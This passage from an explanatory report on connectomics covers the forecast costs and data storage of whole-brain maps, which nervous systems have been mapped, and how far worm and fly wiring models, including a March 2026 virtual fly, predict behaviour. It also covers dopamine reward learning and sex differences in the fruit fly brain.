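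Payne expects E11 Bio to develop millions or even billions of distinguishable barcodes. In December 2024, Payne predicted that PRISM could make whole-brain connectomics at least 100 times cheaper and produce a mouse connectome within five years. The forecast depends on less proofreading, imaging at a tenth of the cost of electron microscopy, and segmentation that is 10 to 100 times cheaper. E11 Bio planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume it images about tenfold every year. Its demonstration covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, so it would need nearly five tenfold increases in volume to reach a whole mouse brain.

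There was little evidence for these savings when Payne made the forecast. Payne said that segmentation was significantly better with barcodes than with greyscale images, but gave no error rate. Balwit, who visited the organisation, wrote that nobody yet knew how much labour barcodes would save.

PRISM would also be difficult to use for human emulation because neurons have to be alive to make the tags. Researchers would have to trace a brain donated after death using software alone, unless the donor had agreed to have viruses delivered throughout their brain while still alive.

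### What a mouse brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion. In a proposal published by IFP, Payne and Marblestone forecast a cost of $30 million, or about 43 cents per neuron.

| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Mouse brain | Human brain |
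|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | The original worm connectome | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for rodents at present | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent larval zebrafish projects | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43 | E11 Bio's forecast of $100 million for a mouse | $100 million | $123 billion |
| $0.43 | Payne and Marblestone's $30 million for a mouse | $30 million | $37 billion |

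The human figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because a human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain, so there is more to image and more wiring to trace for each neuron.

The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in the almost 40 years between the worm and zebrafish connectomes. Payne and Marblestone need it to fall more than 200-fold further, and their schedule has the first mouse connectome ready two years after the work begins. Better software could provide much of that reduction. If Google's forecast is right, proofreading would cost $1.20 to $3.60 per mouse neuron. But imaging with electron microscopes would add another $3 to $4, so the $30 million price also requires much cheaper imaging. Nobody has yet built a light microscope that is both fast and sharp enough.

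It is also lower than E11 Bio's own forecast for a first brain. Balwit reports that the organisation expected to deliver a mouse connectome for $100 million, and Payne mentioned "tens of millions" only for later ones, after someone had paid for the equipment and development. If the first brain took $100 million of the initiative's $150 million, the other four would have to cost $12.5 million each. That is possible, since Payne has suggested that later brains might cost as little as $10 million. But Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to use up the whole budget, even if software does nearly all the proofreading.

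Payne and Marblestone disclose in the proposal that they both have ties to E11 Bio, whose methods they recommend. Their figure may still be right, but a funder would be wise to plan for one closer to Schons's.

Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. Both figures also depend on software having largely replaced human proofreaders. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron.

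### Storing the images

At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain would fill about 1 exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. The Wellcome report gave half that figure, 500 petabytes, which corresponds to one byte per voxel. Popular Science's *Check out the most complete 3D brain map ever made* gives a similar density, more than 1,000 terabytes for a cubic millimetre. A human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least 2,000 times as much as a mouse brain.

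Payne estimates that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, nearly seven times the budget for the five-brain initiative. Barcodes could increase the amount of data, because every colour needs its own set of images. If researchers recorded 20 colours with LICONN's larger voxels, which each cover about two and a half times as much tissue, the images would fill about 8 exabytes.

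Payne proposes processing the images as they come off the microscope and keeping only a compressed version. Tenfold compression would still leave 100 petabytes of the original exabyte. The wiring map is much smaller. If a mouse neuron had 5,000 synapses on average and each took 20 bytes to record, a list of every synapse in the brain would take 7 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive.

But if a team deletes its images, nobody can trace the neurons again with better software. A team that deleted its images just before PATHFINDER came out would have been left with about ten times as many errors as it would have had with PATHFINDER. This matters for the neglected circuits that Byrnes hopes whole-brain maps will include, because someone who became interested in one years later would want to check its connections against the original images, particularly if proofreaders had paid it little attention.

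### Which nervous systems have maps

By December 2026, researchers had complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and a few other small invertebrates, such as the larva of a sea squirt, but not of any vertebrate. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* also lists a fruit fly larva. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the makers of the 1986 worm map pieced it together from five worms, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped the brains of about ten individual worms. They also now have maps of adult flies of both sexes that include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, so they can follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

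The larval zebrafish will probably be next. Google, Harvard and Janelia recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the connectome in 2026. In September, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming, although Google had released a preliminary version that combines the fish's wiring with its recorded activity. That month, a team led by Columbia University published a map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain.

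Maps of mammal brains still cover only small blocks of tissue. Software has traced the neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, but Schons reported in 2026 that people were still correcting the result. Google has begun work on another small section of mouse brain.

| Nervous system | State of the map | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), both sexes | Complete | First map 1986, both sexes remapped 2019 |
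| Sea squirt larva (*Ciona intestinalis*), central nervous system | Complete | 2016 |
| Fruit fly larva | Complete | By 2024 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | Complete, 139,255 neurons | October 2024 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | Complete | By September 2026 |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | Complete, 166,700 neurons | September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | Imaged and segmented, proofreading unfinished | September 2026 |
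| Elephantnose fish | Part of the hindbrain mapped | September 2026 |
| Zebra finch | Fragments mapped | By April 2026 |
| Mouse | About 1 mm³ of visual cortex segmented, proofreading unfinished | 2026 |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of cortex segmented, only partly proofread | 2024 |
| Whole mouse or human brain | Not yet imaged in enough detail to trace neurons and find synapses | December 2026 |

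## Does a wiring map tell how a brain behaves?

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and nobody has yet built a computer model that does everything the worm does. Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds* that the mapping was part of an ambitious plan to relate the animal's genes, nervous system and behaviour. The plan led to landmark discoveries, including the molecules behind natural cell death, but researchers have yet to bring all three together in one account. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a map of the human brain's 86 billion may seem unlikely to explain much.

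The worm map was incomplete, though. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the map of the ventral nerve cord, which runs along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming, without good reason, that a few traced neurons were typical of the others.

Worm simulations now reproduce some basic behaviours by joining a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that crawls as its muscles contract. BAAIWorm, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons and moves a virtual worm towards food in a zigzag. Neither model reproduces a living worm's mating, egg-laying or learning.

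### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the wiring more directly by measuring where signals go. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser and recorded the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict test for a reliable signal. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to pass, but many directly connected pairs showed no signal, and some pairs with almost no wiring between them showed strong signals.

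A signal can also reach a neuron indirectly, through other neurons, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network and repeated the experiment on the simulation. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression. Pairs of neurons that were predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more than other pairs. But the predicted sizes of the responses were so inaccurate that the R² score, which is 1 for a perfect match, was below zero, meaning that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections. The match was still poor, which suggests that some signals don't travel through the mapped connections.

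A neuron called RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses. When Randi and colleagues stimulated it, three types of neuron responded that the simulation had predicted would not. The responses weakened or vanished in worms with a mutation that blocks the release of neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that exchanged signals in normal worms but not in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second.

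Chemical signals explain only part of the mismatch, because the simulation also fitted the mutants poorly. Some of its assumptions about timing may have been wrong. The worms were also not quite normal, since the genetic changes made them crawl at about a fifth of the usual speed or less, and the team immobilised them for recording. The worm may also be an unusually hard case for wiring maps, because a peptide does not have far to diffuse in such a small animal. Randi and colleagues suggest that larger brains could limit the speed and reach of these signals.

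The experiment is less discouraging for maps that include molecules. All three types of neuron that responded to RID have receptors for peptides that RID makes, so a map that marked peptides and receptors, as Byrnes wants, could have suggested these links. Modellers can also get better results by starting with fewer neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Without any stimulus, the model settled into a state that favoured forward movement, a bias that another group had also found.

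### Running the fly's wiring diagram

The best evidence that wiring can predict behaviour comes from FlyWire's map of a female fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an early version of it into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They used a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, one of the simplest ways to represent a neuron that spikes:

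1. Each neuron has a voltage, which starts at a resting value of −52 millivolts. Inputs push it up or down, and without input it leaks back towards rest.
2. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. Its voltage then returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.
3. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input to every neuron downstream, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. The input then fades.

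Two equations describe the voltage v and the input g between spikes:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V_rest is the resting voltage. T, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage follows the input, and τ, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by:

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

One spike arriving through ten synapses therefore raises the neuron's voltage by at most about 0.4 millivolts, and the neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make it fire, so several inputs usually have to arrive close together.

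The sign of w depends on the transmitter that software predicts for each synapse. Shiu and colleagues treat a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They took the remaining constants from earlier work on flies and tuned only the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum.

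Shiu and colleagues compared the model with older and new experiments on how flies feed and groom their antennae. They used optogenetics, a technique based on light-sensitive proteins, to activate or silence particular neurons in living flies.

| Finding in living flies | Cases where the model agreed |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Each of these ten can make the fly extend its proboscis | 8 of 10 |
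| Five of the ten are necessary for the normal response to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Activating a cell type lifts the proboscis, or fails to | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing a cell type weakens the response to water, or fails to | 9 of 11 |

In all, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. That result is less impressive given that only 14 of the 106 cell types in the largest test lifted the proboscis, so always guessing "no" would have been right for about 87 per cent of them. Without that test, the score falls to 84 per cent.

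The surprising predictions are better evidence. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, which responds to low concentrations of salt, attracted flies to food. In the model, it suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in living flies, which became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water. For grooming, two groups of touch sensors in the antenna connect to the same neuron, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. Anyone counting synapses would expect both groups to excite the neuron, but only the first did so in the model, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The model suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody has yet tested this explanation.

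These results depend on the actual wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations. The results also depend on the assumed effect of glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

The model did not predict that a cell type called Usnea is important in feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, and when they disabled a gene needed to make these, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model also missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model are silent unless excited, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect.

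Shiu and colleagues also chose circuits that suit the method. They started with feeding because the whole route from taste neuron to motor neuron lies inside the mapped brain, and decades of experiments had already identified many of its parts. The route is short, and the model leaves out hunger, learning and sleep. The model is much better at predicting whether a neuron matters than how fast it fires, and its makers say the predicted firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. A good list of candidates to test would still be very useful to someone looking for the circuits behind a drive.

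Researchers can also make predictions without running a simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six cell types help the fly recognise shapes. Experiments can now test this prediction.

### Adding a task to the map

In the model by Shiu and colleagues, every synapse has the same strength. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let strengths differ between cell types and used machine learning to find them. Their model covers the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown parameters.

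Lappalainen and colleagues showed the model video clips and adjusted these numbers until a second, small network could work out from the model's activity which way things were moving. The second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly model had to compare past and present. They trained 50 versions this way, without recordings from real neurons.

They compared the ten best models with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 are the fly's main motion detectors. Accurate predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. Models with the right wiring but random parameters predicted responses to light and dark well, but predicted responses to the direction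 of motion poorly. Models trained on the task but given only which cell types connect to each other predicted activity poorly.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not determine how every neuron would respond. A T4c neuron in a real fly responds to upward motion. Among the 50 versions, T4c neurons preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The upward group did best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 for the downward group. A single recording from a real T4c neuron would be enough to choose between the groups. The versions that got T4c right also had the right responses in two types of neuron that send it input, so one measurement can correct several predictions.

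Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. A model trained with the right wiring matched a network's activity with a correlation of 0.85 when the network had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80 per cent. Giving the model rough estimates of connection strength as well raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. Measuring synapse strength could therefore help a great deal.

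Researchers already knew what the motion detection circuit was for. With a circuit that produces loneliness or embarrassment, they would first need a good guess about its purpose. Such a guess is one of Byrnes's four ingredients for understanding part of a brain.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the posts about it. The company then published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model, was one of the five people who built the virtual fly.

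The team connected that model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program went through four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons. Sugar activated taste neurons, for example, and imaginary dust activated touch sensors in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculated how activity spread.
3. The program read the activity of a few chosen neurons. Two types controlled steering, one controlled forward speed, others triggered grooming, and MN9 triggered feeding.
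4. Separate controllers turned these signals into movements of the body, which changed what the fly sensed next.

The walking controller had already learned how to move six legs by imitating real flies, so the brain model did not compute the leg movements. In a living fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, whose circuits coordinate the legs. Eon Systems used only a handful of these neurons and did not model the nerve cord. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

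Eon acknowledges that its results do not prove that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. The team chose by hand how strongly sensory events drove the neurons and how strongly the neurons drove the body, and it called these choices "somewhat arbitrary". The visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues was connected but "decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did. Plasticity, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

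Several critics objected to the word "upload". *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, makes their case most fully. It argues that the body model hides errors in the brain model. If the controllers can already produce walking and grooming, then even random signals, or signals from another animal's brain, could produce movements that look like a fly's. The virtual world was also so simple that the simulated fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. To test an emulation, researchers would have to check whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. An upload of an individual fly would also need that fly's memories.

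Carboncopies is right about the walking but slightly overstates its point about random signals. In the 2024 tests, sugar almost never activated MN9 when the wiring was shuffled, so a fly with a shuffled brain would rarely have eaten. The real wiring probably helped to select the behaviour. But the video could not show this, because a few lines of code that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it tasted sugar would have produced much the same result. Eon could have run the shuffled brain beside the real one as a control.

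Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. If so, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before anyone gave it a body. The demonstration was useful engineering, but it added almost no evidence about whether wiring determines behaviour.

### What the map leaves open

| Missing information | How researchers might get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Measure its size in the images | Direct evidence comes from one kind of connection in mouse cortex |
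| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Predict the transmitter from the images | Some transmitters do both, and some neurons release several |
| Receptors and ion channels | Label proteins in expanded tissue | There are a great many proteins to label |
| Neuromodulators | Map the genes for them and their receptors, and use sensors in living animals | Sensors exist for only a small fraction of them |
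| Electrical synapses | Label the proteins that form them | They are not identifiable in FlyWire's images |
| Glia | Record their activity and gene expression | Nobody knows how much of it a model needs |
| Plasticity rules | Measure synapses before and after learning | Some changes take hours |

Synaptic strength looks the most tractable, because Holler and colleagues found that it is linked to synapse size in mouse cortex. For *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), they recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of tissue to see how strongly one affected the other, then located the same synapses under an electron microscope. They also found that each synapse can release transmitter at an average of at least 2.7 sites, so describing a synapse with a single strength value is a simplification. The neurons were pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex,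 and this relationship may be different elsewhere.

Receptors are harder. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposed crash programme for human emulation, suggests giving each kind of protein its own colour barcode, much as PRISM does for neurons, if the tissue can survive enough rounds of washing. It identifies the labelling as the most likely point of failure, because there may be no way to label enough of the proteins in a cell's membrane.

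Finding a receptor does not always reveal what it does. Some receptors open a channel and change the cell's voltage, which is easy to model. Others start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes points out that these reactions can change almost anything, including the cell's plasticity rules and which genes it uses, over almost any length of time. Jain and Lichtman also note that neuromodulators can reconfigure a whole circuit without any structural change that ordinary microscopy would detect.

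Slow changes are especially easy to miss. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after days. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that offers an explanation. A new taste starts two molecular processes in certain cortical neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find their data baffling. Glia can also work slowly. In the part of the hypothalamus that acts as the brain's daily clock, glial cells called astrocytes change their gene activity over the day and influence when an animal moves about.

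Researchers could infer some of these properties instead of measuring them. Jain and Lichtman suggest recording from some of the neurons in a piece of tissue, mapping all its wiring, and training a model to find the synaptic strengths and other properties that best explain the recordings. The model would be more trustworthy if it also predicted the effect of silencing a neuron or cutting a connection. Jain and Lichtman propose that understanding a circuit should include being able to make such predictions.

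### When a model counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as the least a model must include to count as an emulation. They rate models on seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation, and mark the levels that make up the minimum. A model that meets the minimum is not necessarily accurate, so researchers have to test its accuracy separately by comparing it with a real brain. To count as "whole brain", a model must include at least 90 per cent of the neurons. The two fly models compare with the top of the scales as follows.

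| Scale | Most complete level | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, verified connectome | FlyWire's map of one fly | Repeating pattern assembled from local maps |
| Neurons included | Nearly the whole body | About 91 per cent of the brain | Motion pathways of one eye |
| Cell types | Many, perhaps including glia | Excitatory and inhibitory only | 64 |
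| Plasticity | Full, with synapses appearing and disappearing | None | None once trained |
| Detail of each neuron | Several compartments | One point that spikes | Mostly one compartment, no spikes |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems with feedback | None | None |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | Individual spikes | Changing voltages |

The best-known fly model, by Shiu and colleagues, has real wiring and just passes the 90 per cent threshold, which is a considerable achievement. But both models are at the bottom of the scales for plasticity and neuromodulation, and putting the Shiu model in a virtual body did not change its position on any of the seven scales. None of the animal simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed scores highly on all seven. Shiu is also one of the report's five authors, so he helped write a standard that his own model does not fully meet.

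### Learning the link in small animals

Byrnes argues that researchers cannot copy a brain without understanding it, and his best example is the milk-ejection reflex. When a mother nurses, oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone, which makes the milk flow. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how the cells synchronized their firing, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. According to a 2008 model, the cells coordinate by releasing oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals.

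Someone who knew the purpose of these neurons could write a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling. Without that knowledge, a researcher working from the cells up would have to discover the chemistry first, and might not realise that anything was missing. Byrnes also mentions a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach and still puzzles researchers decades after they mapped it. He took that example from a book and says he has not checked it. He also admits that he knows little about the attempts to emulate the worm.

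Zanichelli and colleagues plan to study how structure relates to activity in small animals, and hope to discover what is missing. Researchers would take all the measurements from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and also stimulate neurons to see what happens. They would add details to a model until it behaved like the animal, to learn which details matter. This partly answers Byrnes, because a complete set of recordings would at least show where a model goes wrong.

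No such recordings exist yet. The best so far cover about half of a worm's neurons and 80 per cent of a fish larva's brain. Most recordings last minutes or hours and are too slow to catch individual spikes, so they could easily miss a process like the one behind taste aversion. Stimulating every neuron is also much harder in a larger animal. A fly's brain has about 19 billion possible pairs of neurons, more than 800,000 times as many as Randi and colleagues covered. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that small, largely independent circuits account for most of the activity in a fly's brain. (An "effectome" is a map of how strongly neurons affect one another.) If experiments confirm the finding, researchers could use the wiring to choose which neurons to stimulate, and could skip most of the pairs.

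Byrnes is pessimistic about copying a whole brain. That pessimism is less of a problem for his hope that connectomes will explain social drives, because researchers studying a drive know roughly what behaviour they want to explain and can test their ideas on living animals. A map that helps them make good guesses, as FlyWire's did for feeding, may be enough for that, whereas an emulation has to get everything important right at once.

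Rules learned from small animals may also not cover everything in a human brain. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal from a dendrite. Byrnes expects many more such oddities. If worms, fish and flies lack them, researchers will have to study them in mammals. Even in mice, researchers can record only about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons at once.

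## Can a map show how reward and social drives are computed?

The fruit fly is the best animal for studying this question, because researchers have mapped its complete wiring and can switch many of its neurons on and off to test predictions based on the map. Flies learn from rewards, and males court females and fight other males, so the species has simple versions of the drives that interest Byrnes.

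### How dopamine teaches a fly

A fly learns which smells to seek or avoid in two structures called the mushroom bodies, one on each side of the brain. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) analyses the wiring of these structures in the map of half a female fly's brain that Google and Janelia released that year. Each mushroom body contains about 2,000 Kenyon cells, most of which receive signals about smells. A Kenyon cell has about six inputs and fires only if several are active at once, so each odour activates only a small percentage of the cells.

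The axons of the Kenyon cells run side by side through 15 compartments. In each compartment they form synapses on output neurons, some of which make the fly approach what it smells while others make it retreat. Dopamine neurons also send axons into the compartments, and they do the teaching:

1. An odour activates a few Kenyon cells.
2. Something good or bad happens, and dopamine neurons release dopamine in certain compartments.
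3. In those compartments, the synapses between the active Kenyon cells and the output neurons become weaker.
4. The next time the fly meets the odour, those output neurons respond less. If they normally make the fly retreat, it now finds the odour more attractive.

A simple rule describes the usual case:

Δw = −η × k × d

Here w is the strength of a synapse from a Kenyon cell to an output neuron, k is the activity of the Kenyon cell, d is the amount of dopamine and η sets the speed of learning. The real rule varies between compartments, in some cases because the dopamine neurons also release a second transmitter. This rule takes d as given, just as the temporal-difference equation takes the reward r as given. To explain what a fly finds rewarding, researchers have to find out what makes the dopamine neurons fire.

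### What reaches the dopamine neurons

Li and colleagues traced the inputs to all of the mushroom body's dopamine neurons, which number just under 160. About 3,200 neurons, one in seven in the map, make five or more synapses onto at least one of them. A typical dopamine neuron has 31 such inputs, only six of which have ten or more synapses. Most inputs are therefore weak, and the wiring alone does not show how large their combined effect is.

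Dopamine neurons that look alike tend to have similar inputs, and Li and colleagues sorted them into about 40 groups that may have different functions. Some groups receive signals from the region that handles taste. Others receive direct feedback from the mushroom body's output neurons, so what a fly has learned can affect what it learns next. A few input neurons connect to both reward and punishment neurons. They might excite both, or their transmitter might excite one type and inhibit the other.

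Otto, Pleijzier and colleagues (2020), in *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila*, used this kind of wiring to make predictions and then tested them. Earlier experiments had shown that dopamine neurons in a compartment called γ5 help the fly learn that an odour predicts sugar, and also that an odour no longer predicts an electric shock. Nobody knew whether the same neurons did both.

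The team sorted the 20 dopamine neurons of one γ5 compartment into five subtypes by shape. They then traced 821 neurons that provide input to these cells or to dopamine neurons in two other compartments. Only one subtype, with three cells, received direct feedback from an output neuron of the same compartment. The team predicted that these three cells would handle the missing shock, because they receive a signal about what the fly has learned to expect, and that cells with input from the taste region would handle sugar.

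To test this, they taught flies to associate an odour with a shock, then presented the odour twice without one, which normally weakens the memory. They had engineered certain dopamine neurons to stop transmitting at 32 °C. When they warmed the flies to block one set of γ5 neurons, the memory did not weaken, but the flies could still learn about sugar. Blocking another set had the opposite effect.

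This is good evidence that different cells do the two jobs, but weaker evidence about the three feedback cells, because the genetic tools did not mark exactly those three. Another tool blocked eight γ5 neurons whose axons cross the brain by the same route, and this changed neither kind of learning.

Otto and colleagues also tested three groups of neurons that seem to carry taste signals to the dopamine neurons. They used light to activate each group while flies smelled an odour. The flies learned to avoid the odour when one group was activated and to like it when another was, but activating the third group produced no learning. Researchers who ran only this test might have dismissed the third group, but blocking it impaired learning about a bitter chemical. The team suspects that this group contains cells for both pleasant and unpleasant tastes, whose effects cancel when they all fire together.

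### What the wiring could not tell

The name "reward neuron" can mislead, because activating these neurons can also cause aversion. In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) activated all the fly's reward dopamine neurons at once. The flies showed immediate aversion in their feeding, their movement and where they chose to be, yet they also learned to approach odours paired with the activation. This is probably because dopamine affects the same output neurons in two ways, by exciting them directly and by changing the synapses that reach them. Li and colleagues had found synapses for both routes, but the wiring did not show that the routes have opposite effects on behaviour.

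Other dopamine neurons affect learning only in combination. *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, a 2023 study, found that activating certain γ5 neurons on their own taught flies nothing. Activating them together with reward neurons from other compartments made flies learn less from the reward, whether they were hungry, thirsty or satisfied. These neurons may help to signal that an animal has had enough.

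A fly larva has only eight dopamine neurons that reach its mushroom body, so researchers can study them one by one. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* combines wiring data with recordings, activation and inhibition of these neurons, and concludes that four of the eight each represent a different aspect of punishment. One of the four is especially important for learning about salt. Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* that single dopamine neurons can also affect movement and the recall of memories, so learning may be only part of what each cell affects.

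Fly researchers can test ideas from a map quickly because they have genetic lines that each mark a few cell types. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* (2025) adds more than 800 lines, covering about 300 types. While making them, the researchers noticed that one set of mushroom body output neurons differs strikingly between individual flies, and even between the two sides of one fly's brain. A single connectome would therefore make one of these arrangements look standard.

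### One species, two sets of social drives

A male and a female fly can hear the same courtship song and respond differently. Researchers can compare their brains to look for where the same information starts to produce different behaviour. Janelia, Google and their partners made this comparison possible for a whole brain in September 2026, when they published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord.

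The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which co-led the work, reports that the map's neurons belong to 11,710 types. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, puts the number of synaptic connections at 124 million in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Software had found about 312 million, but a 2025 preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues reports that only 40 per cent of these had both ends on a proofread neuron, so the 124 million figure presumably leaves out the rest.

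*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) matches the male's cells with those in earlier maps of females. The abstract lists 8,069 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in form, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ in form, but they connect so widely that 12 per cent of male neurons have different wiring, compared with 4 per cent of female neurons. The paper's preprint had put these wiring figures at 18 and 8 per cent, so they seem to depend heavily on how researchers decide that a difference is real.

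The sexes hardly differ in the neurons that bring information in from the senses. Of 337 types of neuron that carry visual signals into the central brain, only one exists solely in males. The differences lie mostly deeper in the brain, where shared signals take separate routes:

- **Song.** In both sexes, neurons called vpoEN respond to courtship song. In females they excite a neuron that opens the vaginal plate, which allows mating. Males lack that neuron, and their vpoEN cells connect to one of the P1 neurons, a male-only group that promotes courtship and aggression.
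- **Sight.** Neurons that help a male track a female connect to a cell type called AOTU008 in both sexes. In males, AOTU008 has an extra axon branch, and 57 per cent of its output goes to cells that are male-specific or differ between the sexes.
- **Smell.** Males give off a pheromone that makes other males more aggressive. The map revealed a pathway from the cells that detect it to neurons that suppress courtship song, which may help to stop males courting each other.

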